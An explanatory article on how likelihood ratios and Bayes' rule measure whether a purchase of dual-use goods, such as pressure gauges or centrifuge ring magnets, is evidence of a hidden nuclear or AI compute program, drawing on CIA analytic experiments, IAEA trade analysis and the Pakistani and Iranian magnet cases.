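# How diagnostic a purchase is as evidence of a hidden weapons or compute program

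## How can a purchase be evidence of a hidden program?

Procurement analysis uses a country's or company's purchases to infer what it is building. Governments have relied on it most to detect secret nuclear weapons programs. A state can hide a weapons plant underground, but it often has to order machines and materials from foreign suppliers, who keep records and sometimes share information with customs officers. Researchers have since begun to ask whether orders for chips, transformers or cooling equipment could similarly reveal a large, undeclared group of AI accelerators (chips built for AI computation).

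It is hard to infer a secret program from a purchase because almost nothing such a program needs is used only by secret programs. Vacuum pumps, strong magnets, high-strength aluminum and precision machine tools all have large ordinary markets. Export-control officials call such goods dual-use items, meaning goods with civilian or conventional military uses as well as uses in a program that governments restrict or forbid. An intercepted order for a dual-use item always has both innocent and guilty explanations, and often several of each.

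The gas centrifuge, the machine at the center of the best-known disputes, is a good example of the problem. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while bomb material is usually around 90 percent. A centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium in gas form inside a tube, called the rotor, so fast that the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. The rotor wall is thin, around a millimeter or less in common metal designs. The stress from spinning depends on the wall's density and speed, so a thicker wall would add weight for the motor and bearings to carry without letting the rotor spin faster. The lower end turns on a small pivot. In several designs, a pair of ring magnets, one on top of the rotor and one fixed to the casing above it, holds the upper end upright without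 contact.

A single gas centrifuge enriches a small amount of uranium only slightly, so a plant supplying a weapons program links thousands of identical centrifuges. The program therefore needs thousands of thin tubes and matched magnets. But artillery rockets also use high-strength aluminum tubes, and loudspeakers and electric motors also use ring magnets.

### Likelihood ratios and odds

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how well evidence separates two hypotheses. For a purchase, it is the probability that a country with a hidden program would place the order, divided by the probability that a country without one would. The second probability is the innocent purchase rate. A ratio of 1 means the order is equally likely either way, so it carries no information about whether a program exists. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more diagnostic the purchase.

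The ratio matters because of its place in Bayes' rule, the eighteenth-century theorem on how evidence should change a probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Write the same line for "not H", divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1970 paper on research he took part in as a CIA analyst, gives the rule as R = PL, where the posterior odds (R) equal the prior odds (P) times the likelihood ratio (L). It includes a military example. If foreign troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, the deployment has a likelihood ratio of 2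 to 1 and doubles the analyst's earlier odds on war.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials think there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a hidden program, which is odds of 1 to 19. A purchase with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the odds to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84 percent. A purchase with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10 percent, so the officials should still think that there is probably no program.

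A purchase is stronger evidence of a hidden program when fewer countries without a program make it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 countries in the same position have a program, and 80 percent of those 50 place the order, which makes 40 buyers with a program. If 0.8 percent of the other 950 countries also place it, they add about 8 buyers, so 40 of the 48 buyers have a program. If 40 percent of the other countries place it, they add 380 buyers, so only 40 of the 420 buyers have a program.

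The starting point matters too, as these illustrative figures show:

| Prior probability of a program | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |

Two officials who agree on the likelihood ratio for a purchase can still disagree widely about whether a hidden program exists, because they started with very different estimates of how likely one was. This is a reason to keep the ratio separate from the conclusion, since examining the purchase can settle the ratio but not the starting estimates.

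Not seeing a purchase is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio below 1. If, again for illustration, 60 percent of hidden programs and 5 percent of innocent countries would place a visible magnet order, then seeing no order has a ratio of 0.40 to 0.95, or about 0.42. That lowers a 5 percent suspicion to about 2 percent. The drop is modest because a program may well have bought its magnets unseen.

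### Why "consistent with" is not a measure of strength

Reports on procurement often say that a purchase "could be used for" a weapons program or "is consistent with" one. Read literally, these phrases mean only that the probability of the purchase given a program, the numerator of the likelihood ratio, is not zero. They leave out the denominator, the probability of the purchase given no program. A purchase can fit a weapons program perfectly and still be no evidence of one if it fits every other explanation equally well.

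In a worked example from the CIA, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Nicholas Schweitzer imagined an analyst in the mid-1970s who thought it 10 percent likely that Israel was planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. The Israeli finance minister then described the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst judged that the minister would be 99 percent likely to talk that way if an attack was coming and 80 percent likely if it was not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, so a statement almost perfectly consistent with a coming attack raises its probability only from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

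Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, did the most to establish this idea in the intelligence profession, and he called it diagnosticity. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986, and its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* explains the idea with a medical comparison. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause one. Heuer thought analysts commonly discover that most of the evidence for their favorite explanation is similarly consistent with other explanations.

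Heuer had come to the problem through the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. For a decade, CIA officers fought over whether Nosenko was genuine or a Soviet plant. James Bruce, a former CIA analyst, recalls in CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* that Heuer was persuaded first by the long case against Nosenko and then by the case for him, and began to wonder how two opposed arguments could both look so well supported. He decided that each was a lawyer's brief, with evidence picked to support its side. Arguments over suspicious shipments often take the same form.

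His remedy was a table with the hypotheses across the top and the items of evidence down the side. The analyst takes one item at a time, judges how well it fits each hypothesis, and removes any item that fits them all. The analyst then tries to disprove the hypotheses, and the one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.

This protects against a one-sided case, but it has a weakness when applied to purchases. An order may be consistent with both a centrifuge plant and a rocket factory, yet be ten times more common for one than for the other. A table that marks both cells "consistent" omits this difference. Heuer recognized the problem and suggested that analysts could fill the cells with probabilities where the case allowed it.

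The strength of the evidence also depends on what "no hidden program" means, since the phrase covers many different situations. In Zlotnick's example, a great power threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops toward the border. The movement would be strong evidence of a coming invasion if the only alternative were ordinary peace. But weeks of threats and propaganda have already ruled that out, and the only remaining alternative is that the great power is applying every pressure short of war, including troop movements. The movement is nearly as likely in that case as it is before an invasion, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1. The same applies to purchases. An order for tubes is strong evidence of a hidden program if the alternative is a country with no use for tubes, but much weaker evidence if the alternative is a country that builds rockets. This was the central issue in the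 dispute over the aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy before the 2003 war.

### The CIA's experiments with Bayes' rule

The agency had tried putting numbers on such judgments years before Heuer's book, partly because of findings from psychology laboratories. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which students drew poker chips from one of two boxes, one with 60 percent red chips and the other with 40 percent, and gave odds on which box they had. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 in favor of the redder box. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the correct odds on that box are a little over 5 to 1, and after 56 red and 44 blue they are well over 100 to 1. The students shifted their odds in the right direction but by far too little. In a second experiment, with invented intelligence reports, subjects whose own likelihood ratios implied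 odds of 19 to 1 on war typically gave odds of 2 to 1.

People seem to make two opposite mistakes with evidence. They count evidence as support when it merely fits their theory, and they fail to combine pieces of evidence that do carry some weight. One proposed remedy for the second mistake was to use Bayes' rule, with the analyst judging only the likelihood ratio for each item and a machine multiplying the ratios.

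In the summer of 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence tested this on past crises, beginning with the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The analysts started from January 1962, with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles there. By then agents and refugees had produced more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. The analysts gave each new item a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating between 0 and 1, then raised the ratio to the power of the rating. An item with a ratio of 1.5 and a rating of 0.5 therefore counted as about 1.2. The odds against had fallen to 3 to 1 by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October.

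That was a respectable result, but Zlotnick saw a problem. Analysts had to count several reports of the same event as one item, because otherwise repeated reporting would look like stronger evidence, and this left few items. With so few items, the final odds depend mostly on the starting odds. If the replay had started at 100 to 1 against missiles, the same evidence would have left the odds at 10 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick suggested that the best an analyst could do might be to report how far the evidence had moved the odds since the start.

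Another replay covered the Korean War. According to the summary in *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (2020), the probability of a large-scale Chinese intervention rose from 0.1 in mid-September 1950 to 0.75 by mid-November. Replays are flawed because the people assigning the ratios know what happened. Zlotnick acknowledged that the ratios had to reflect what analysts thought at the time. He also explained that live tests were little better, because nothing happens in most weeks and it takes a great many weeks to catch one surprise.

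Charles Fisk ran a live test of Bayesian estimation, which he describes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Six senior analysts from six CIA offices put the probability of an attack in September at anywhere from 20 to 85 percent. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate and separately listed the events that had influenced them. These lists were combined into a single master list of roughly independent events. For every event, each analyst estimated how probable it was if war was coming, how probable it was if war was not coming, and how likely it was to have occurred at all. A modified version of Bayes' rule turned those answers into a second probability of war, which became the prior for the following week.

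No war came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had stayed below the intuitive one throughout, so an official who relied on the calculation would have been less alarmed, and rightly. For the sixth, it stayed above. This is thin evidence that the method forecasts better, because it covers one month in which the feared event did not occur, and any procedure that lowered the probabilities would have done just as well. Fisk did not claim otherwise. He was impressed by the record the procedure left, which he called an accounting system for analysis. Before the experiment, analysts who disagreed accused each other of ignoring facts, and nobody could check. The record showed that one analyst had treated Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's September visit to Beijing as irrelevant, while another had treated it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

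### Why the methods stayed marginal

By the mid-1970s the agency's Office of Political Research had used the Bayesian technique for three series of reports, on North Vietnam, on the Soviet Union and China, and on the Arab-Israeli conflict, and readers liked them. Schweitzer, who described the project, acknowledged its limits. The reports were at least three days old when they went out, which was too slow for a crisis. The method needed a question that could be divided into separate outcomes and a steady flow of relevant information. In the early studies, some analysts adjusted their numbers to steer the result. The studies had correctly predicted only that nothing would happen, so nobody knew whether the method could warn of an actual event.

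Culture mattered at least as much. In *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, Heuer (1978) reported that country analysts first reacted to such proposals with anything from skepticism to hostility, though most later thought the work had been worthwhile. They saw each event as unique and distrusted any model that discarded what they knew about the country. He concluded that most of the variables that mattered in foreign policy could not be quantified, and that "the narrative essay will remain the dominant art form". The agency did eventually adopt his own table of hypotheses, which needs no numbers. Bruce dates its rise to the years after the September 11 attacks and the failure over Iraqi weapons, and the US National Academies noted in 2011 that introductory classes for intelligence analysts included structured techniques of this kind.

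Zlotnick granted a deeper objection, that Bayes' rule guards against errors in combining judgments but much of the trouble lies in the judgments themselves. A practical analyst would rather have evidence with probabilities based on something like an insurer's statistics than a better formula for combining guesses.

The likelihood ratio is easier to estimate for a purchase than for a minister's speech. Schweitzer considered identifying military units from photographs a perfect use of Bayes' rule. If a group of ten tanks appears in 90 percent of motorized rifle battalions and 10 percent of infantry units, then seeing ten tanks has a ratio of 9 in favor of a motorized rifle battalion. Analysts began with informed guesses at such figures and later supplemented them with a study of known units. An order for magnets or machine tools is a similar case, because trade records and manufacturers can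 give some idea of how many ordinary firms buy that kind of part, and in what sizes and quantities. It is harder to estimate how often hidden programs place such orders, because few programs' purchases have since come to light.

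## What makes one purchase more telling than another?

Analysts can estimate only roughly how often hidden programs buy a given item, but this uncertainty has a limited effect on the likelihood ratio. If eight of ten known programs ordered the item, the true share among all hidden programs could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top only about doubles the ratio. The rate of innocent purchases can vary by a factor of hundreds, which changes the ratio by the same factor.

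The number of innocent buyers therefore matters most. That number depends on how closely the specification matches the suspected use, how many units the buyer wants, who the buyer is, and whether the law lets that buyer have the item.

### Adding detail to one order

Pressure transducers are gauges that turn pressure into an electrical signal. Centrifuge plants use them to monitor uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas that centrifuges enrich, and governments restrict exports of the types suited to this. Chemical plants and semiconductor factories use the same types, as Versino, Cojazzi and Contini note in *Understanding nuclear trade*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

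Suppose a country with a modest chemical industry orders some, and officials suspect it of hiding a centrifuge program. The invented figures below give the probability that such a country would place an order fitting each row's description in a given year. Each row adds one detail to the rows above it.

| What officials know about the order | Probability with a program | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio |
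|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure gauges of some kind | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| They resist uranium hexafluoride | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| The buyer wants 500 of them | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| The buyer wants them packed for sea freight | 48% | 8% | 6 |
| The buyer is a trading company with no known factory behind it | 24% | 1% | 24 |
| The buyer did not seek the export license that the law requires | 18% | 0.25% | 72 |

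Both probabilities fall with every row, because fewer orders fit a longer description. The ratio moves only when a detail is more common in one group of orders than in the other:

**new ratio = old ratio × (share of program orders with the detail ÷ share of innocent orders with the detail)**

Counting only purchases of equipment that resists uranium hexafluoride rules out more than half of the countries without a hidden program and few of those with one. The likelihood ratio is still only 2, because chemical plants also handle corrosive gases.

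The quantity ordered is more telling. A plant with thousands of centrifuges needs gauges throughout its piping, while a modest chemical industry might replace a few dozen a year. But the same quantity would be weaker evidence in a country building a semiconductor factory. If 30 percent of such countries ordered 500 gauges for innocent reasons, the ratio would be 2 instead of 6. A small order would also be weak evidence, and a careful program may place only small ones. Renda, Kim and colleagues list dividing purchases among several suppliers as one way to hide them in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*.

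The request for sea-freight packing leaves the ratio at 6, because 80 percent of each kind of buyer make it. Mentioning the packing may still make a report seem better informed.

Buying through a trading company makes the order more suspicious, because most honest factories order in their own name or through a distributor the manufacturer knows. If the buyer had been a working semiconductor plant, the likelihood ratio would have dropped to about 1, since such plants place these orders whether or not their country has a secret program.

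The last row depends on the law. A firm with an honest use for a restricted gauge can usually apply for a license, so few honest firms buy without one, and an unlicensed purchase triples the ratio. Under sanctions that close the legal route to everyone, honest factories smuggle too. If three-quarters of both groups bought without a license, the ratio would stay at 24. A licensed purchase does not rule out a hidden program, because a front company can get a license by lying about the end use.

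The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, grades such details in its Physical Model. This internal reference work covers every step in producing nuclear material and lists the equipment, materials and techniques that may indicate each step. According to Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value*, every indicator is rated strong, medium or weak by how specific it is to one step. Agency staff and consultants assign the ratings by judgment.

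Renda and colleagues define the same ratings differently. A strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for an activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. These definitions give awkward results when translated into ratios. A strong indicator would have an infinite ratio, which hardly any dual-use item could have. A medium indicator turns up in every program, so its ratio is 1 divided by the innocent purchase rate, which could be 1.1 or 1,000. The gauge order at the bottom of the table would count as weak despite its ratio of 72.

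Reed and Feldman want to rate necessity separately from specificity. A program can make centrifuge rotors from either maraging steel, a very strong alloy, or carbon fiber, so neither is necessary. They also want to rate relevance to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride is a poor guide to which nuclear process a country is running, since several use it, but an inspector who found some undeclared would always want to know why it was there. So the same substance can have a low likelihood ratio for one pair of hypotheses and a very high one for another.

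### False reports put a ceiling on the ratio

The figure of 72 applies only if the order happened as described. Officials usually have only a report of it, from an informant, an intercepted message or a shipping record, and some reports are wrong.

If false reports of suspicious orders arise 5 percent of the time when there is no program, the probability of a report without a program is at least 5 percent. The probability of a report with a program cannot exceed 100 percent, so a report can be at most 20 times as likely with a program as without one, however incriminating it is. If false reports arise 1 percent of the time, the limit is 100 times.

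Most reports fall well short of the ceiling, because hidden programs do not always place the order in question. Let p be the probability of the order with a program, q its probability without one, and f the probability of a false report when no order took place. If officials hear of every real order, then:

ratio for the report = [p + f(1 − p)] / [q + f(1 − q)]

For the order in the last row, p is 0.18 and q is 0.0025. With f at 0.05, the ratio for the report is 0.221 divided by 0.052, or about 4. An official who began with a 5 percent suspicion would reach 79 percent if certain of the order, but only 18 percent based on the report alone. The ratio rises to about 15 if false reports are cut to 1 percent, and to about 52 if they are cut to 0.1 percent. Seizing the shipment or getting the supplier's invoice can therefore strengthen the case more than another incriminating detail from the same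 informant.

The 5 percent is the share of innocent countries that attract a false report. It is easily confused with an informant's track record, which is the share of the informant's reports that prove true. The track record depends partly on how many of the countries the informant watches really have programs, so an informant who earned a good record watching countries that mostly have them may still produce many false reports about countries that do not.

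### Searching produces matches by accident

Officials often learn of an order because somebody searched for orders like it. If customs analysts scan 10,000 innocent orders for a profile that an innocent order fits by accident one time in 1,000, they should expect about ten matches. The chance that they find none is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Such a search would nearly always find a match even without a hidden program, so finding at least one has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

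If a hidden program also places one order that fits the profile perfectly, the analysts should expect 11 matches instead of 10, and any single match has a 1 in 11 chance of being the program's. The total is also weak evidence, because chance alone moves it up or down by about three. If accidental matches are independent, finding k matches is k/10 times as likely with the program as without it, a ratio of 1.1 for 11 matches.

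A program that buys repeatedly is easier to notice. If it places ten matching orders, the analysts should expect 20 matches in total, and finding 20 is about 67 times as likely with the program as without it. This calculation holds only if they know how often innocent orders match by accident. If the true rate is one in 500, innocent orders alone will produce about 20 matches.

A match to the same profile is much stronger evidence when analysts did not find the order by searching for that profile. If a supplier mentions an order for an unrelated reason, and it turns out to fit a profile that only one in 1,000 innocent orders fits, the match can favor a hidden program over an innocent explanation by up to 1,000 to 1.

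Real searches have had similarly modest yields. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a project by two nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, which investigates illicit networks. For one study, analysts started with 55 organizations that the American and Japanese governments had named as buyers for Pakistan's nuclear program. They used trade records to find those buyers' foreign suppliers, then looked for the suppliers' other Pakistani customers. This produced 3,080 new names from 36,000 shipments. During the research, the US government placed at least six of the newly identified customers, or about one in 500, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions.

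The project also trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild records. The training data covered a country's trade but left out shipments by companies with reported links to the country's weapons program. The network therefore rebuilt ordinary shipments well and unusual ones badly, and analysts examined the shipments with the largest errors. They took 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data, and the US government later listed at least four of those companies. One lead was a company with no trace online or in company registers, about half an hour's drive from a known enrichment site. It had received lathes, heat exchangers, valves and ball bearings. The records did not describe the goods well enough to show whether any were of a restricted type.

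Six in 3,080 and four in 50 are not error rates, because some of the other names may also have been buyers for a weapons program. A government may take years to list a company, may never list it, or may list it for reasons it does not publish. The figures also do not give a likelihood ratio, which would require knowing how many companies that the method did not flag ended up on the list. The Pakistan study looked for the buyers behind a known nuclear weapons program, which is easier than inferring from purchases that a program exists.

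The project was much more accurate at a narrower task, recognizing companies already on government lists. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, a simpler model flagged 46 as belonging to such companies, including some whose names were spelled differently in the records. Analysts checked the flagged shipments in about an hour and found two mistakes. Such a check is seldom possible when the question is whether a purchase served a hidden program.

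### What customs data can count

To replace invented percentages with real ones, analysts need to know how many ordinary buyers there are. Almost every country collects customs declarations, but they are hard to use for this count because customs officers classify goods for taxation, while export controls depend on technical performance. As Nelson, a former IAEA trade analyst, explains in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods*, one controlled item may travel under many customs codes, and one code may cover many items, most of them uncontrolled. Depleted uranium is a rare exception with a code of its own. Exporters also choose the code themselves and may make mistakes or lie. Arterburn and colleagues tried screening shipments by product code and found it of little use for discovering new suspects.

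Versino and colleagues give the pressure gauge as an example. A single six-digit code covers every instrument for measuring the pressure of liquids or gases, from cheap dials to restricted transducers. They suggested separating the instruments by price, because restricted transducers sell for around $1,000, more than ordinary gauges and less than the most sophisticated ones. They took two years of monthly exports to one unnamed country and kept only the months in which the average price was between $800 and $1,200, which left a much smaller set of points for an analyst to ask about.

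The paper includes no check against the actual goods, so it is unknown how many of those points were restricted transducers. Monthly statistics can also mislead. Ten gauges at $100 and ten at $1,900 average $1,000, though none sold for close to that. Versino and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best on records of single shipments or on months with very little trade.

In *Estimation of trade flows related to export-controlled dual-use items*, Versino and Cojazzi (2011) tried to estimate Europe's dual-use trade as a whole. They counted 2,231 entries in the European Union's control list and found that member states shared no official figures on trade in these items with each other or with the European Commission. Customs statistics could generally give only an upper bound on this trade, because each customs code also covers uncontrolled goods.

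An upper bound is still useful because an analyst who counts the whole category as innocent purchases of the controlled item will overstate the innocent purchase rate and so understate the ratio. If the ratio is high even then, the purchase is good evidence, provided exporters declared their goods honestly.

The public data have grown since, but they still contain the same kinds of information. One Joint Research Centre dataset holds 95,332 trade records for 2016 to 2020, each giving the two countries, the year, the type of goods, the value and the weight. The *Nuclear Trade Atlas* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, May 2026) also draws on customs statistics that governments report to the United Nations. Such data can show that a country has a chemical industry that buys many gauges. Of the details in the table above, they include at best a rough quantity, but not the exact specification, the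 buyer or the license.

Licensing records contain those details, and Nelson proposed training a model on them. License applicants have to identify the controlled item, so the model could learn to distinguish past licensed shipments of one item from unlicensed shipments under the same codes. Licensed goods made up 2.7 percent of American exports by value in 2018, so a model that called every shipment uncontrolled would seem about 97 percent accurate without finding any controlled goods. To correct for this, Nelson's design adds artificial examples of controlled shipments. Nelson did not test the proposal on real data. A successful test would show how well the model recognizes controlled goods, but most of those goods have legitimate buyers.

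Even perfect records can't establish a very high ratio, because there are only about 190 countries. If no country had ever bought an item without having a program, we could be 95 percent confident only that the innocent rate was below 3 divided by 190, or about 1.6 percent. If 80 percent of programs bought the item, that would support a ratio of about 50. A ratio in the hundreds needs some other basis, such as an engineering argument that the part fits nothing else or a count of individual companies or orders. Manufacturers' sales records would be especially useful for such a count. *Open Source and Trade Data for Non-proliferation* (Stewart, 2014) treats what businesses know about their own products and customers as a separate category of trade data from government records. Similar counts matter for AI chips, where the question is how many each owner has.

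### What suppliers report

A supplier often knows about a suspicious order before customs does, and an order the supplier refuses never appears in customs data. The IAEA set up a unit to analyze nuclear trade in November 2004, after Libya's secret weapons program was exposed. Tarvainen (2009), who led the unit, recalls in *Unfair Trade* that the agency had detected weak signs in Libya beforehand but did not know whether they were important.

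In 2006 the unit began asking governments to share, voluntarily and in confidence, what their companies had noticed. By the end of 2007 it had contacted some 20 states, and several were supplying information on refused exports and on inquiries that companies had not filled. The premise was that a secret program has to buy sensitive items on the open market and leaves traces when it does. An inquiry can also include details missing from trade statistics, such as the exact specification and the would-be buyer's name.

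Tarvainen gives no figure for how many of these inquiries led to a secret program. Even a complete count would be hard to turn into a ratio, because companies report the inquiries that strike them as odd, and nobody records the thousands of similar ones that seemed normal. An analyst would need those to estimate the innocent purchase rate. A company that has just had export-control training may also report more inquiries, which would look like a rise in suspicious buying.

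Later accounts describe the unit's workload and methods, but not how often it is right. Baute and Ardhammar (2018), in *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade*, write that it produced about 90 reports in 2017 for the groups that evaluate each state. They also expected growing legitimate nuclear trade to add to worries about misuse. Mead, in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, describes analysts comparing the quantities, dates, names and addresses in a country's declarations with public trade records. When something does not fit, the agency asks the country about it or sends inspectors. A likelihood ratio of 3 or 4 is enough to justify a question, though not an accusation, and the answer is new evidence with its own ratio.

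### Bayesian networks of proliferation

Some researchers have tried to put the whole assessment into one mathematical model, a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked factors, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the factors feeding into it. When an analyst enters evidence about one factor, software updates the others by Bayes' rule. Because the links record which pieces of evidence depend on each other, the network can avoid counting overlapping signs twice, which is a bigger problem when there are several purchases to combine.

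Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has built several of these models. One estimates a state's propensity to seek nuclear weapons from social factors, such as leadership, domestic politics and national identity, and technical factors, such as economic capability and access to fissile material. This helps with the prior odds but doesn't give a likelihood ratio for a purchase. *Bayesian Model Development for Analysis of Open Source Information* (White, Whitney and Gastelum, 2013) describes a later shift from a single comprehensive model to a set of smaller, linked ones, so that each could draw on the right specialists.

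Tests of these models mostly compared them with human opinion. *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* presents a network that predicts how likely a country is to take part in international nonproliferation arrangements. The researchers validated it by examining how much it helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of experts. *Bayesian network analysis of nuclear acquisitions* presents a model that starts from an organization's motives and resources and updates its likely routes to a weapon as evidence arrives. The paper checks whether the model's results for a few simple scenarios agree with intuition. Such checks can catch a badly built network but not a mistake that the experts share. If the experts all wrongly believed that an item had no innocent use, the network's probability tables would contain the same error.

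Historical data are a partial alternative. *Probabilistic Model Using Correlates of Sensitive Technologies and Expert Judgement* combines statistical findings on which states have sought nuclear weapons with expert opinion, partly because the factors behind that decision change over time. But states' past decisions again inform the prior odds, and there are too few of them to estimate probabilities for each type of pump or magnet.

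More recent work has not solved this. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help states hide a program and technologies that help others detect it. Detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with 20, to reflect a general view that detection is ahead. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and say analysts lack the data to specify the probabilities with confidence.

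For most dual-use items, the innocent purchase rate is still an expert's estimate, and a small change in it can matter a great deal. If 80 percent of programs buy an item and an expert puts the innocent rate between 0.2 and 2 percent, the likelihood ratio is between 40 and 400. A purchase would then raise a 5 percent suspicion to somewhere between 68 and 95 percent.

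## How conclusive is an order for ring magnets?

The rate of innocent purchases is especially hard to estimate for ring magnets, because loudspeakers, motors, telephones and centrifuges all use them. In the 1990s Pakistan sought them for a centrifuge plant that American intelligence had known about for more than a decade. In 2011 an Iranian trading company asked for 100,000 of them, and experts still disagree about what they were for. Iraq bought magnets for years and put them in missile guidance systems and electricity meters.

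### What the magnet does

The rotor in an early centrifuge turns about a thousand times a second, and an ordinary bearing at its upper end would wear out. Instead, two ring magnets hold that end upright by attracting each other. If the rotor leans, the rings slide out of line and the attraction pulls them back. The attraction also takes some of the rotor's weight off the pivot.

Size and tolerance matter because the lower ring spins with the rotor. If a 44-gram ferrite ring about 5 centimeters across sat a tenth of a millimeter off center, at a thousand turns a second it would push sideways with a force of very roughly 170 newtons, about the weight of 18 kilograms. The ring therefore has to fit its seat to within a few hundredths of a millimeter.

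A designer has more leeway on strength, because narrowing the gap between the rings can make up for a somewhat weaker magnet. Manufacturers describe strength by the maximum energy product. They multiply the magnet's own field by the opposing field demagnetizing it, and take the highest value. The unit is the megagauss-oersted (MGOe), equal to about 8 kilojoules per cubic meter. Samarium-cobalt magnets, common in aircraft radar and computer disk drives, reach about 20 to 32 MGOe, according to Physics Today. Ferrite, the cheap dark ceramic in most loudspeakers, reaches roughly 1 to 4.

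### Pakistan's purchases

In 1991 Pakistan tried to buy ring magnets from a German firm, Magnetfabrik Bonn. The journalist Mark Hibbs reported the details in 1995, and Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis (2013), in *Ring Magnets*, later used them to judge the Iranian inquiry. Pakistan first indicated that a company, Telephone Industries, wanted rings 52 millimeters across and 8 high, with a 36-millimeter hole. (Hibbs calls the 36 millimeters the ring's thickness, but a ring 52 millimeters across cannot have walls that thick.) Pakistan later changed the outer diameter to 52.8 millimeters and the hole to 36.8, and set tolerances of a few hundredths of a millimeter.

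The first request had a believable innocent explanation, because telephones contain magnets and round-number dimensions suit many products. The second is much harder to explain that way, because few telephone parts need a ring that accurate and the new dimensions matched the magnet in the P-2, a centrifuge that Pakistan had developed from a stolen German design. The magnet was a grade of alnico, an alloy of aluminum, nickel and cobalt, with an energy product of 18 kilojoules per cubic meter.

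The attempt failed, but Pakistan had another supplier. Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* mentions 1989 reports that China had already provided magnets to stabilize the centrifuges at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment site. In December 1994, a Chinese state company completed a deal to sell Pakistan 5,000 custom-made ring magnets for $70,000. The Hoover Institution traces this account to an intercept by the U.S. National Security Agency. The customer was the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, according to Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*.

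The buyer was a lab that ran centrifuges and ordered thousands of custom rings, so their intended use was clear without comparing them with loudspeaker parts. At two per machine, the rings would have equipped 2,500 centrifuges, at a time when Kahuta had perhaps 3,000 in operation.

Yet the sale added almost nothing to the case that Pakistan had a program. Kahuta first enriched uranium in April 1978, and the United States cut off aid a year later after learning of the plant, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). An official who was already 99.9 percent sure of the program, and gave the sale a likelihood ratio of 100, would have become 99.999 percent sure.

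The sale was much better evidence about China. American law required sanctions for supplying such equipment to a plant outside international inspection, and until the intercept Washington had reason to doubt that China was still doing so. In May 1996, after four months of negotiation, China promised not to sell such equipment or otherwise help uninspected nuclear facilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* reported that China did not admit the sale and that the Clinton administration did not impose the sanctions.

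### The Iranian inquiry

In late 2011 an inquiry appeared on a Chinese commercial website under the name of Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars, an Iranian trading company. The writer claimed to represent "a great factory in south of Iran" and asked for 100,000 ring magnets made of barium strontium ferrite. David Albright, a former IAEA inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, published the inquiry in February 2013 in a report titled *Ring Magnets for IR-1 Centrifuges*. The IR-1 was Iran's main centrifuge. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, it descends from the Pakistani P-1, whose designs and parts A.Q. Khan passed to Iran.

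Albright's case rested mostly on the dimensions. He wrote that the ordered magnets had the same inner diameter and thickness as the IR-1's and that their outer diameter differed by less than half a percent. Iran would need "some minor re-design" of the rotor's top cap and the bearing to use them. These passages survive in Moon of Alabama's *Iran Buys Magnets That DO NOT FIT Its Centrifuges* (2013), a blog post hostile to him. Albright had worked with a centrifuge expert and an unnamed European government, and he blacked out the dimensions because he considered them sensitive.

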